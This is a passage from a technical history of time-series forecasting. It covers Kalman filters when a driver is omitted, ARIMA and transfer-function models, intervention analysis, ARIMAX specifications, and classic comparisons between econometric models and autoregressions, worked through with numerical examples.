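For a forecast one step ahead, knowing the driver's values through tomorrow reduces the error by 0.464. Measurements up to today account for 0.104 of that reduction, or 22 percent, and tomorrow's value accounts for the other 0.36. At three steps ahead, the share from measurements up to today falls to about 5 percent. Measuring the driver adds little because its current value can already be estimated roughly from past values of y, and neither source contains future shocks.

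Before buying data on a driver, a forecaster should therefore ask whether anyone can predict that driver. A forecast of tomorrow's x with an error variance of 0.36 is no better than extrapolating from today's x. Halving that variance to 0.18 cuts the error in y from 0.61 to 0.43, a much larger improvement than the step from 0.714 to 0.61.

The 22 percent figure depends on the numbers chosen here. Measuring the driver matters more when it is hard to estimate from y. If the noise variance were 4 rather than 0.25, measuring x up to today would provide 54 percent of the possible reduction at one step. Measurement also matters more when the driver changes slowly, because today's reading is then a better predictor of tomorrow's value.

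### When the model leaves out a driver

All of these results assume that the forecaster has the right model. The filter's stated variance depends on that assumption too, because the equations for P and K contain no observations, so P follows the same path however large the forecast errors are.

In the step example, a forecaster who assumes a random-walk level, a noise variance of 1 and a level variance of 0.129 gets a gain of 0.3 and a calculated standard deviation of about 1.2 for the forecast error. When the level shifts, the errors are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4, the same as with simple smoothing. All five fall outside the calculated 95 percent interval of ±2.3, which never widens. The model treats most of each error as noise, although the cause is a permanent change.

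The problem gets worse if the forecaster assumes a constant level, with var u = 0, because the gain then shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. If the forecaster starts with an estimate of 100 and a variance of 1 for it, then sees twenty values at 100 and twenty at 110, the estimate reaches only 104.9, with a stated standard deviation of 0.16. Control engineers use the term divergence when the actual error becomes very large compared with the stated one.

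A driver can cause similar problems without any jump. Suppose the forecaster of the hidden-driver series correctly sets the noise variance to 0.25 but models the driver as a random walk that hardly moves, with a variance of 0.032 per step. The gain is again 0.3, and the filter calculates a forecast error variance of 0.36, but the actual mean squared error is 0.83. An interval that should contain 95 percent of outcomes therefore contains about 80 percent. The forecast errors also have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.29, so yesterday's error partly predicts today's.

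The usual way to test a filter is to check its forecast errors. If the model is right, they average zero, have no autocorrelation (engineers call such errors white) and have the variance that the filter calculates. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in systems with constant coefficients, the forecast errors are white if and only if the state's random shocks are white, provided the measurement noise is white and independent of those shocks. If the model omits a persistent driver, the shocks are autocorrelated, and so are the forecast errors. In practice, a badly chosen variance can also produce autocorrelated errors, so a failed test doesn't identify the fault.

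A real application can fail the test and still be useful. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) describes a filter for a simulated epidemic, calibrated on Italy's third wave of Covid-19. Its forecast errors were autocorrelated, which the paper reports as a limitation. The paper attributes this to the filter receiving daily inputs with interpolated values in between, and says the resulting errors were predictable and barely affected the estimates of the state. That may well be right for estimating how many people are infected now, but a predictable error could be used to improve a forecast. The paper recommends estimating the inputs as the data arrive.

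A forecaster whose errors are white has used the series' own past fully, but outside information may still help. The correct filter for the hidden-driver series has perfectly white errors, yet the driver it does not observe accounts for 80 percent of the variance of y, and knowing that driver in advance would cut the error by almost two-thirds. The test for white errors can also miss a wrong model. In this example, simple smoothing with its best weight, 0.55, leaves errors with an autocorrelation of only 0.05 at lag 1, and a forecaster would need about 1,800 observations to tell that from zero with the usual margin of two standard errors.

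### Repairing the filter

The easiest fix is to raise the state variance. In the example with the sluggish random walk, raising var u until the gain reaches 0.55 lowers the mean squared error from 0.83 to 0.78. As in exponential smoothing, a higher gain makes every forecast between real shifts noisier.

A forecaster can avoid some of that drawback by raising the variance only when the data warrant it. In *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026) changed the update so that a surprising observation increases the variance of the state. Their example is a level that jumps after step 20, in a model whose level variance is only a ten-thousandth of the noise variance. Neither the standard filter's estimate nor theirs moves far at step 21, but the new filter's uncertainty has grown, so it gives the observation at step 22 much more weight and catches up quickly.

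A single surprising value could be a freak reading, which a filter should ignore, or the start of a new level, which it should follow. Many robust filters guard against freak readings by discounting any observation that is far from the forecast. In simulations of a moving object, Shen and colleagues found that a filter of this type was the most accurate when the measurements contained outliers, while their own did better when the object changed velocity in ways the model did not include. In a simplified model of the atmosphere with 60 variables, two of the robust filters did worse than the standard one after the system's outside forcing changed, because they rejected one correct observation after another for being far from an outdated forecast. Shen and colleagues' filter takes 10 to 20 times as much computing time as the standard filter, which is extremely fast.

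Another repair adds a state to the filter for the correlated part of the shocks. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* does this automatically by searching for the extra dynamics that leave the least autocorrelation in the forecast errors. The added state substitutes for the missing driver. In the hidden-driver example, such a repair could at best match the correct filter's 0.714, because it still has only past values of y to learn from.

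If the forecaster knows when an outside event happened, an intervention term is better. It is a covariate equal to 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and its coefficient is the size of the effect. In the step example, if the forecaster knows the opening date and gives the size a vague prior with mean zero and variance 100, the first error is still 10, but the gain at that step is 0.99 rather than 0.3, so the next forecast is 109.9. This is the same as raising the state variance by 100 for one step, and the gains that follow are close to those of a filter that has just started.

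### Structural models with regression terms

During the 1980s the econometrician Andrew Harvey and others built forecasting models out of these parts. A structural time-series model describes a series as the sum of a level, a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, much like Holt-Winters, but each component has its own random shocks and the Kalman filter works out the weights. Covariates enter as a regression:

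y(t) = level(t) + season(t) + p·x(t) + e(t)

In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, Harvey and Durbin (1986) applied such a model to monthly casualties before and after the seat belt law of 31 January 1983, and compared it with the ARIMA-based approach. R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* describes a data file with the kind of information such a model can use: the distance driven, the price of petrol, and a variable that is 1 in months when the law was in effect.

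The date of the law was known in advance, but British casualty figures from before 1983 could not show how large its effect would be. Past data can show how casualties vary with distance driven, but using that relationship to forecast next year's casualties requires a forecast of next year's driving. The level covers slow changes that have no variable of their own, such as safer cars or better roads.

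The coefficient p can itself be a state that drifts over time. Researchers later used this approach when lockdowns changed French electricity demand in 2020. The filter revises the coefficient after each forecast error, but only while the covariate is nonzero. In summer, when the heating variable is zero, forecast errors don't change the heating coefficient, and the filter's variance for it grows until cold weather returns.

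Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, used the same structure to estimate the effect of an advertising campaign. They fitted the model to data from before the campaign, predicted what sales or site visits would have been without it, and subtracted the prediction from what happened. Their covariates were mostly control series, such as sales of the same product in countries without the campaign. A control series predicts well because it responds to many of the same causes as the target series, including unmeasured ones, though it usually isn't a driver itself. Past values of the target series also reflect these causes, but only a control series includes shocks from the current week.

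That advantage is available only in hindsight, because the prediction for each week of the campaign uses the control series' actual values for that week, as in the last column of the table above. A company forecasting next quarter's sales would have to forecast the control series first.

The method also requires that the campaign not affect the controls. If American advertising also raises sales in Canada, a model that uses Canada as a control will overestimate what American sales would have been without the campaign, and so underestimate the campaign's effect. Even with valid controls, small effects are hard to detect. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a year of daily data followed by a six-month campaign, 256 times for each size of effect. The model missed a 1 percent rise in about 90 percent of the simulations and detected a 25 percent rise in most of them. Its 95 percent intervals contained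 the true effect about 95 percent of the time. But the simulated series had the same kind of drifting level and coefficients as the fitted model, and a Kalman filter's stated uncertainty is most reliable when the model matches the process that generated the data.

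## 1970 to 1976: ARIMA models and their extension to outside variables

A forecaster has to describe how a series arises before running a Kalman filter. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, two British statisticians, showed how to get a usable description from the series itself. Their 1970 book, *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, set out a family of models called ARIMA and a procedure for choosing among them by inspecting autocorrelations. This method uses autocorrelation more explicitly than any other classical forecasting method.

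### The parts of an ARIMA model

The letters AR stand for autoregressive, which means that the model regresses the series on its own lags. Yule's sunspot equation, with two lags, is an AR(2) model. MA stands for moving average, a weighted sum of the latest random shock and a fixed number of earlier ones. Slutzky's ten-term sum contains the latest shock and nine earlier ones, so it is an MA(9). With one term of each kind, the model is an ARMA(1,1):

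y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t) − θ·ε(t−1)

Here ε(t) is a random shock, uncorrelated with earlier shocks. Nobody observes the shocks directly, but if the model is right, they equal its one-step forecast errors. The next forecast is therefore c plus φ times the latest value, minus θ times the latest error. Some books and programs put a plus sign before θ, so their θ has the opposite sign.

The I in ARIMA stands for "integrated" and refers to differencing. If the series has no stable mean, the forecaster replaces it with its changes, y(t) − y(t−1), fits an ARMA model to those and adds the forecast changes to the last observed value. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model has p lags, d rounds of differencing and q earlier shocks. The number of rounds largely determines the long-range forecast. Without differencing, the forecast returns to the mean. If the model has no constant, the forecast levels off with one round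 and follows a straight line with two.

Box, Hillmer and Tiao (1978), in *Analysis and Modeling of Seasonal Time Series*, trace differencing to rules that had worked in practice. One was exponential smoothing, which Muth had shown to be the best forecast for a random walk with noise, an ARIMA(0,1,1) process. Another came from industrial control, where engineers had found that a controller worked much better if it responded to the running total of past deviations as well as to the latest one. For a simple type of system, that rule is optimal when the disturbances follow the same ARIMA(0,1,1) model.

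### Choosing a model from the correlations

Box and Jenkins worked in three stages, which the forecaster repeats until the result is satisfactory: identify a candidate model, estimate its coefficients, and check whether its errors still contain any autocorrelation. For identification, the forecaster differences the series until it looks stationary and then compares two plots with these patterns:

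| Model | Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations |
|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | Fade gradually | Stop after lag p |
| MA(q) | Stop after lag q | Fade gradually |
| ARMA(p,q) | Fade gradually | Fade gradually |

These patterns are harder to read in plots estimated from a limited number of observations. Hamaker and Berkhout (2025), in *Autoregressive moving-average models*, simulated series of 150 values from known models and found that the expected patterns were not very consistent. The same difficulty arises in the hidden-driver example, where the first three partial autocorrelations are 0.64, 0.17 and 0.05. With 150 observations, an estimate has to exceed about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so a forecaster would miss the second partial autocorrelation almost half the time and choose an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.64.

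That mistake raises the forecast's one-step mean squared error only from 0.714 to 0.738. It matters more for interpreting the coefficient, because the driver's persistence is 0.8, not 0.64. Today most forecasters let software fit many candidate models and keep the one that scores best on a criterion that penalizes extra coefficients.

For monthly data with a yearly pattern, Box and Jenkins differenced twice, once against the previous month and once against the same month a year earlier. The simplest forecast of this kind for next January is last January's value plus the rise from last December to this one. A seasonal ARIMA model refines it with two moving-average coefficients. If w(t) is the twice-differenced series, then

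w(t) = ε(t) − θ₁·ε(t−1) − θ₂·ε(t−12) + θ₁θ₂·ε(t−13)

Box and colleagues explain that the resulting forecast starts with an exponentially weighted average of recent months. This is then corrected by another weighted average, of the errors that similar crude forecasts made in the same month of earlier years. Like Holt-Winters, the method can treat a mild January as a lasting change and carry the error into the forecasts for February and the next January.

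### What Wold's theorem guarantees

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold had supplied the theoretical justification in 1938. Wold proved that any stationary series is the sum of a part that its own past predicts perfectly, such as a fixed cycle, and a weighted sum of present and past shocks:

ε(t) + ψ₁·ε(t−1) + ψ₂·ε(t−2) + …

The shocks are uncorrelated with one another. There may be infinitely many weights ψ, but an ARMA model with a few coefficients can usually approximate them closely.

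The theorem is about correlations and makes no claim about causes. It defines each shock as the error of the best linear forecast from past values, whatever produced that error. In the hidden-driver example the shock works out as

ε(t) = u(t) + e(t) + 0.28·u(t−1) − 0.52·e(t−1) + …

which mixes today's change in the driver with measurement noise and remnants of earlier disturbances. No event in the world corresponds to it. The theorem applies equally to Yule's pendulum and to Slutzky's sums, so a good fit is no evidence that past values cause later ones.

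### Why a driven series fits an ARIMA model

The hidden-driver series is an ARMA(1,1), although its movements come from outside. To see this, subtract 0.8·y(t−1) from y(t). The driver's past drops out, which leaves

y(t) − 0.8·y(t−1) = u(t) + e(t) − 0.8·e(t−1)

The right-hand side has variance 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.77. Neighbouring values share one e term, so their covariance is −0.8 × 0.25 = −0.2, and values further apart are uncorrelated. A moving average ε(t) − θ·ε(t−1) has the same variance and covariances if (1 + θ²)·var ε = 0.77 and θ·var ε = 0.2. The solution is θ = 0.28 and var ε = 0.714, which is also the Kalman filter's error variance.

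The coefficient 0.8 thus describes the persistence of the driver. If that persistence falls to 0.5 while the driver's variance stays at 1, the series still equals the driver plus noise, but the fitted model is wrong and its mean squared error rises to 1.11. Most of that rise is unavoidable, because even the best forecast from lags would have an error of 1.05. However, the model's 95 percent interval, which relies on the old error variance, would contain only about 88 percent of outcomes. If the driver lost all its persistence, the fitted model would have an error of 1.62, above the 1.25 from predicting the mean. A forecaster who knew the driver's values in advance would have an error of 0.25 in all three cases.

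Granger and Morris (1976) worked out which models describe sums of independent series. An AR(1) plus white noise gives an ARMA(1,1), and two AR(1) series with different coefficients give an ARMA(2,1). Granger and Morris expected mixed models to turn up often, because most economic series are totals of many parts and contain measurement error. Psychologists apply the same result to diary data. *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling* describes the ARMA(1,1) as an indirect way to fit an AR(1) process measured with error.

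Hamaker and Berkhout caution that these rules cannot be used in reverse to infer the underlying process from an ARMA model. An ARMA(1,1) with coefficients 0.8 and 0.28 could come from a hidden driver or from a process in which yesterday's value affects today's. If the shocks are normally distributed, no one can distinguish the two from data on y alone, however long the series. The two processes respond differently to an intervention, such as the utility paying for one unit less use today. This leaves tomorrow's use unchanged in the hidden-driver series but lowers it by 0.52 in the other process, provided the payment acts like any other shock.

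The coefficients can sometimes rule out the explanation that a series is a single driver plus noise. If the driver is a positively autocorrelated AR(1) process and the noise is independent, θ has to lie between zero and φ. Hamaker and Berkhout imagine a heavy drinker whose consumption carries over from day to day, and for whom a random event also has a delayed effect the next day. If that delayed effect adds to the carry-over, θ is negative in the notation used here, so such a driver plus independent noise could not have produced the series.

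Zellner and Palm extended the argument to systems in which several economic variables affect one another and also respond to outside drivers. In *Time series analysis and simultaneous equation econometric models* (1974), they showed that one can often solve such a system for each variable separately, and that the solutions, called final equations, are ARMA models. Wallis (1977), in *Multiple Time Series Analysis and the Final Form of Econometric Models*, likewise treated ARMA models of single variables as a form of the causal system's solution.

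Howrey (1980), in *The Role of Time Series Analysis in Econometric Model Evaluation*, gives a small system that shows the steps. With invented numbers and names for its variables, it might describe a firm:

output(t) = 0.5·output(t−1) + 0.5·orders(t−1) + shock

orders(t) = 0.4·output(t−1) + spending(t) + shock

Public spending is the driver. Putting the second equation into the first gives

output(t) = 0.5·output(t−1) + 0.2·output(t−2) + 0.5·spending(t−1) + shocks

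If spending varies randomly from month to month, a forecaster who doesn't observe it can treat it as part of the shocks, and output then follows an AR(2). The coefficient on the second lag, 0.2, is the effect of output on orders (0.4) times the effect of orders on output (0.5). If customers changed how they order, this coefficient would change even if the firm still responded to orders in the same way.

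When spending and both shocks have variance 1, the full system forecasts output one month ahead with an error variance of 1. The error variance is 1.25 for the equation with spending but without orders, and 1.5 for the AR(2). Spending data up to today are enough for this improvement, because spending affects output only after a month. Howrey presents this ranking as a general result, but it assumes that the forecaster knows the true equations, which economists rarely do.

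Howrey also notes that output has an ARMA form only if the driver is itself a random process. If the driver follows a fixed path instead, as when a factory opens once, its effect stays in the equation as a separate term.

### The step example

If a forecaster fits an AR(1) model with mean 100 and coefficient 0.8 and leaves it unchanged when the factory raises the series to 110, every one-step forecast made after that is 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108, which is 2 too low. The five-step forecast is 100 + 0.8⁵ × 10 = 103.3, which is 6.7 too low. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 0.7 gives the same forecasts as simple smoothing with a = 0.3, so its forecasts rise toward 110.

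| Observations at 110 | AR(1): shortfall one step ahead | AR(1): shortfall five steps ahead | ARIMA(0,1,1): shortfall at any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The AR(1) forecasts better one step ahead until the fifth observation, because it gives the latest value a weight of 0.8. It never fully recovers because its formula includes the old mean as a constant, which differencing removes. Whether to difference therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster thinks the drivers' effects will last or fade.

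In practice the forecaster would notice that the errors no longer average zero and would re-estimate the model. After ten values at each level, the sample mean is 105 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.85. An AR(1) model with these estimates forecasts 109.3 one step ahead and 107.2 five steps ahead. These forecasts are much better, but at longer horizons they still approach 105, a level the series has never taken.

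### Transfer functions

Box and Jenkins did not confine themselves to a series' own past. Their book also covers transfer functions, which relate a series to a measured input whose effect may arrive late, build up or die away. A simple case is

effect(t) = δ·effect(t−1) + ω·x(t)

and the series is this effect plus ARMA noise. A lasting one-unit rise in x adds ω at first and ω/(1 − δ) in the end. The British grid operator's effective temperature has this form, with δ and ω both equal to 0.5.

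The noise term lets the forecaster use lags to model whatever the input leaves unexplained, such as the persistent part of British demand that temperature doesn't account for.

### Los Angeles ozone and intervention analysis

Box and Tiao (1975) applied the same idea to events. In intervention analysis, the input is a 0-or-1 variable for the event, and the forecaster chooses a form for its effect, such as an immediate step or a gradual build-up. Their main example was monthly ozone in Los Angeles from 1955 to 1972.

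Deutsch, Sims and Pfeifer (1979), in *Identification and Modeling of Dynamic Intervention Effects Associated with Public Policy Decisions*, describe the events and Box and Tiao's estimates of their effects. In early 1960 a new rule reduced the reactive hydrocarbons allowed in petrol, and the Golden State Freeway opened and diverted traffic from downtown. From 1966, new cars had to have redesigned engines. Box and Tiao modelled the combined effect of the 1960 changes as a single step. For the 1966 change, they allowed for an effect that grew every year, with separate rates for summer and winter because sunlight and air temperatures differ between the seasons.

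The step was −1.09 units of ozone (standard error 0.13), about a fifth of the average for 1955 to 1957. The yearly effect of the engine changes was −0.25 in summer (standard error 0.07) and −0.07 in winter (standard error 0.06). Because the petrol rule and the freeway came at the same time, no analysis of this series alone could show how much of the step each caused.

The estimated size of the step also depends on the fitting method. In the documentation of SAS, a statistics package, fitting the same model by maximum likelihood gives −1.33 for 1960 and leaves the summer and winter figures nearly unchanged. According to the documentation, the seasonal moving-average coefficient is sensitive to the fitting method.

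Deutsch and colleagues objected that Box and Tiao had chosen the dates and shapes of the effects beforehand. They tested each new month against everything before it and found no shift in 1960. The only possible change they found was a temporary one from July 1966 to August 1967, with a confidence interval of −1.52 to 0.73. They concluded that the measures had no effect.

That conclusion looks too strong. In the SAS fit, the typical monthly error is 0.80, so a shift of 1.09 is easy to miss when new months are tested one at a time. Deutsch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a test reliably detected shifts of 2 percent, but 2 percent of the early ozone level is only about 0.1. They also differenced the series once more than Box and Tiao did, so their model lets the level wander permanently without any outside cause and can absorb a lasting fall as part of that wandering. Their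 objection does show how much an estimated effect can depend on the assumed noise.

According to SAS, forecasting with such a model requires the user to supply the inputs' future values, which is easy for a law that stays in force. But the summer effect then keeps growing by 0.24 a year. At that rate, starting from the SAS forecasts for 1973, ozone in the summer months would reach zero within 10 to 15 years. The real effect had to level off once most old cars had gone, but nobody could tell from the data up to 1972 when that would happen.

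### ARIMAX and regression with ARIMA errors

There are two common ways to add a covariate x to an ARIMA model, and they look confusingly alike. With one lag and no differencing, an ARIMAX model puts the covariate next to the lagged series:

y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + β·x(t) + ε(t)

A regression with ARIMA errors puts the lag in the error term instead:

y(t) = β·x(t) + n(t), with n(t) = φ·n(t−1) + ε(t)

R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010), a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, explains why β has different meanings in the two models. In the regression, β is the effect of a one-unit rise in x. In the ARIMAX model, the resulting increase in y(t) also raises y(t+1) through the lag, and so on. A lasting one-unit rise in x therefore raises y by β at first, then by β + φβ, and eventually by β/(1 − φ). The table shows this effect for the factory when φ = 0.8.

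| Days since opening, counting the first | Effect in regression with AR(1) errors, β = 10 | Effect in ARIMAX, β = 10 | Effect in ARIMAX, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 44.6 | 8.9 |
| Long run | 10 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

The factory adds 10 immediately and permanently. When φ is 0.8, only the regression can represent this. An ARIMAX model with β = 2 gets the long-run effect right but spreads it over weeks. Reading its β as the size of the effect would understate the effect by a factor of five.

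Hyndman prefers the regression because it is easier to interpret, though he sees little difference between the two for forecasting. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* gives the same advice. Hyndman adds that if the errors need differencing, one has to difference both y and x, because otherwise two unrelated series that both wander can appear to be connected. Users also have to check which model their software fits. In 2010, the arimax function in one R package fitted transfer functions, not the ARIMAX model.

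### How a lag can hide a driver's effect

In 2000 the political scientist Christopher Achen presented a conference paper titled *Why Lagged Dependent Variables Can Suppress the Explanatory Power of Other Independent Variables*. Researchers often add last period's value of the outcome to a regression to deal with autocorrelation, and the coefficients on the causes they care about then shrink.

The algebra is short. Suppose the truth is a regression with AR(1) errors, y(t) = β·x(t) + n(t), where x has autocorrelation f from one step to the next and n has autocorrelation ρ. A researcher regresses y(t) on x(t) and y(t−1). The lag contains n(t−1), which helps predict n(t), so it gets a positive coefficient g even though y has no effect on its own future:

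g = ρ·var n / (var n + β²·(1 − f²)·var x)

The lag also contains x(t−1), which resembles x(t), so the lag's coefficient includes part of the driver's effect. The coefficient on x falls from β to β·(1 − f·g).

If β = 1, both variances are 1 and both autocorrelations are 0.8, then g is 0.8/1.36 = 0.59 and the coefficient on x is 0.53, about half the true effect. The next table compares this regression with others. In every row except the first, the forecaster knows x(t) in advance.

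| Variables in the forecast of y(t) | Coefficient on x(t) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| y(t−1) only | none | 0.72 |
| x(t) only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x(t) and y(t−1) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| x(t), x(t−1) and y(t−1) | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Using the cause alone gives the correct coefficient but a worse forecast than using the lag alone. Adding the lag to the cause almost halves both the forecast error and the coefficient. A forecaster might accept that, but a company that used 0.53 to plan a price change would expect about half of the true immediate response. The model in the last row is equivalent to regression with AR(1) errors. Its forecast error is about a third lower than the simple ARIMAX model's in the row above, so the choice between the two can matter for forecasting as well.

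The coefficient on x is suppressed more as x becomes more persistent. As f approaches 1, g approaches ρ and the coefficient approaches β·(1 − ρ), or 0.2 in this example. The implied long-run effect is then 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, which is correct. So when a driver changes slowly, much of the error comes from reading its coefficient as its whole effect.

Keele and Kelly (2006) used simulations to examine the size of the bias in *Dynamic Models for Dynamic Theories*. They agree that a lagged outcome biases the other coefficients downward if the errors remain autocorrelated, and that including one is sometimes the wrong choice. They still consider it appropriate when the theory itself is dynamic, meaning that past values really influence the present, as with lynx numbers.

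Wilkins (2018), in *To Lag or Not to Lag*, argues that the remedy is more lags, not fewer. If y depends on its own last value with coefficient φ and the errors also have autocorrelation ρ, subtracting ρ times the previous period's equation gives

y(t) = (φ + ρ)·y(t−1) − φρ·y(t−2) + β·x(t) − ρβ·x(t−1) + ε(t)

The remaining error is uncorrelated over time, and the coefficient on x(t) is again β, the immediate effect. PoliSciData's *Why ADL(2,1) Isn't a Universal Fix for Serial Dependence* argues that this set of lags, two of y and one of x, suits only some processes. If last month's x also affects y directly, the same subtraction produces a term in x(t−2), which the equation does not include.

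## 1972 to 1983: Lag-based forecasts against causal models of the economy

While statisticians were developing ARIMA models, governments and banks were forecasting the economy with large systems of causal equations. One equation might explain consumer spending by income and wealth, and another might explain investment by sales and interest rates. A computer solved dozens of these equations together, using values that economists supplied for outside drivers such as tax rates and government spending. From 1972 on, several tests found that these systems often forecast no better than models that used only a series' own past, even though they used much more information.

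### Seven models of the American economy

Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, compared forecasts from seven econometric models with those from autoregressions, which predict each variable from its own past values. Milton Friedman had argued that a good fit to past data partly reflects "the persistence of the investigator", so a fair test needs data that the model's builder has not used. Cooper re-estimated all seven models on data from 1949 to 1960, then used them to forecast each quarter up to 1965 one quarter ahead, given the actual values of the outside drivers.

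The autoregressions had the smallest errors for 18 of the 33 variables or groups of variables in Cooper's summary, including unemployment, wages and most interest rates. One causal model, by Gary Fromm, was best for seven, including real GNP, and four others shared the remaining eight. The count may understate how well the autoregressions did, because they had to beat the best of seven models, and nobody in 1960 could have known which would be best. However, the count also gives dividends as much weight as GNP.

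Stephen Goldfeld, whose own model was among the seven, objected that Cooper had ignored the models' latest errors. If a model's forecast of consumer spending was too low last quarter, it will probably be too low again. Other researchers had allowed for this in one model and cut its one-quarter-ahead errors by about 25 percent. The earlier example with autocorrelated errors supports his objection, because a forecast from the driver alone was less accurate than one from the lag alone. A causal model can therefore lose to an autoregression even if its account of the causes is correct.

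In *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, Nelson (1972) tested a large model that economists at the Federal Reserve Board, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania had built. Nelson compared its one-quarter forecasts with those of a separate ARIMA model for each variable. The large model fitted the estimation period better, but the ARIMA forecasts were generally more accurate afterwards.

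*The Ex Ante Prediction Performance of ... Econometric Models* (J. Phillip Cooper and Nelson, 1975) also examined combined forecasts. (Ronald Cooper, of the seven-model study, is a different person.) Combining two forecasts can help even when one is clearly worse, because their errors differ. If two forecasts have equal error variances and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 25 percent lower than either forecast's.

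### Exchange rates

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, is the best-known study in which causal models lost to lag-based forecasts. It tested three leading models of exchange rates. All three explain a rate by differences between two countries in money supply, income and short-term interest rates. Two also include expected inflation, and one of those two includes trade balances as well.

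The monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the remaining data one month at a time, re-estimating the models and forecasting again after each addition. The baseline was a random walk, which is the persistence forecast. They gave the models the covariates' actual later values so that poor forecasts could not be blamed on the difficulty of predicting the covariates.

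None of the three models beat persistence at any horizon in forecasting the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the pound, the yen or a weighted average of currencies. The table gives root mean squared errors, roughly in percent, for a variant that uses price levels in place of money supplies.

| Exchange rate | 1 month: persistence | 1 month: best of the three models | 12 months: persistence | 12 months: best of the three models |
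|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Weighted average | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

Persistence did not forecast well either. Its typical error for the yen a year ahead was 18 percent. More elaborate lag-based methods, including long autoregressions, generally did no better, so the last value contained nearly all the useful information in the series' past. Meese and Rogoff tried many variants and found a few successes, though with so many variants some would probably succeed by chance. The largest success for a causal model was in forecasting the yen-mark rate twelve months ahead, where its error was 16.0 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for persistence.

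The causal models may have forecast poorly because 45 months of data are too few to estimate their coefficients. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) instead took most of the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research, trying between 150 and 660 combinations for each model. No combination beat persistence at horizons under twelve months. At 36 months the best combinations had errors 30 to 50 percent lower than persistence, but Meese and Rogoff had picked these with hindsight and warned that the results were "essentially in-sample".

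Surprisingly, a model given the actual later values of its covariates can still forecast worse than one that uses only lags. In the hidden-driver example, suppose a forecaster knows x in advance but multiplies it by b instead of the correct 1. The mean squared error is (1 − b)² + 0.25, which exceeds the 0.714 from lags alone only if b is below 0.32 or above 1.68. So the coefficient has to be badly wrong, or the model has to be missing something important. Allowing for autocorrelated errors made the exchange rate models much more accurate, but not enough to beat the lag-based forecast.

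Another likely problem is that the exchange rate also influenced the covariates, so they were not drivers in the strict sense. In the companion study, none of the variables appeared to be free of influence from the others. A central bank may raise interest rates because its currency is falling. A regression then mixes the effect of interest rates on the currency with the bank's response to the currency, and the mixture can change whenever the bank behaves differently.

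### False relationships between wandering series

Some of the relationships in causal models may never have existed. In 1926 Yule had reported a correlation of 0.95 between England's death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both had fallen over several decades for unrelated reasons.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often regressions show a significant relationship between unrelated series. They generated independent random walks of 50 steps, regressed one on up to five others, and applied the usual significance test, which should give a false positive only 5 percent of the time. They did this 100 times for each number of covariates, then repeated the experiment with the step-to-step changes.

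| Unrelated covariates | "Significant" results, levels | Average share of variance "explained", levels | "Significant" results, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 46% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 59% | 6% |

The test fails because it treats 50 autocorrelated observations as if they were 50 separate pieces of evidence. For two unrelated stationary series whose autocorrelations fade like those of an AR(1), with lag-1 values f and g, the variance of their estimated correlation over T steps is about

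(1/T)·(1 + fg)/(1 − fg)

When f and g are both 0.8, as for the driver in the hidden-driver example, the second factor is 1.64/0.36 = 4.6. Fifty observations then contain about as much evidence as eleven independent ones. As f and g approach 1, the formula becomes inaccurate and the problem gets worse.

Granger and Newbold also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. The regression seemed to explain 99 percent of the variance when fitted to levels, but none when fitted to yearly changes and corrected for the number of covariates.

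A false relationship is especially harmful to forecasts because the regression does not use the latest level of the series. Over 50 steps, a random walk with shocks of variance 1 has an average variance of about 8.3 around its mean. A regression that seems to explain a quarter of this still leaves errors with a variance of around 6, while persistence, which forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one, has an error variance of 1.

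McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, replies that a careful researcher would notice the strong autocorrelation in the residuals and re-estimate the equation with a correction for it. With that correction, false findings occurred at close to the proper rate in McCallum's simulations of several typical cases. This defends regression well, but Granger and Newbold were criticising published work that had skipped this step. It also does not explain the exchange rate results, since Meese and Rogoff made such corrections.

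### Relationships that change with policy

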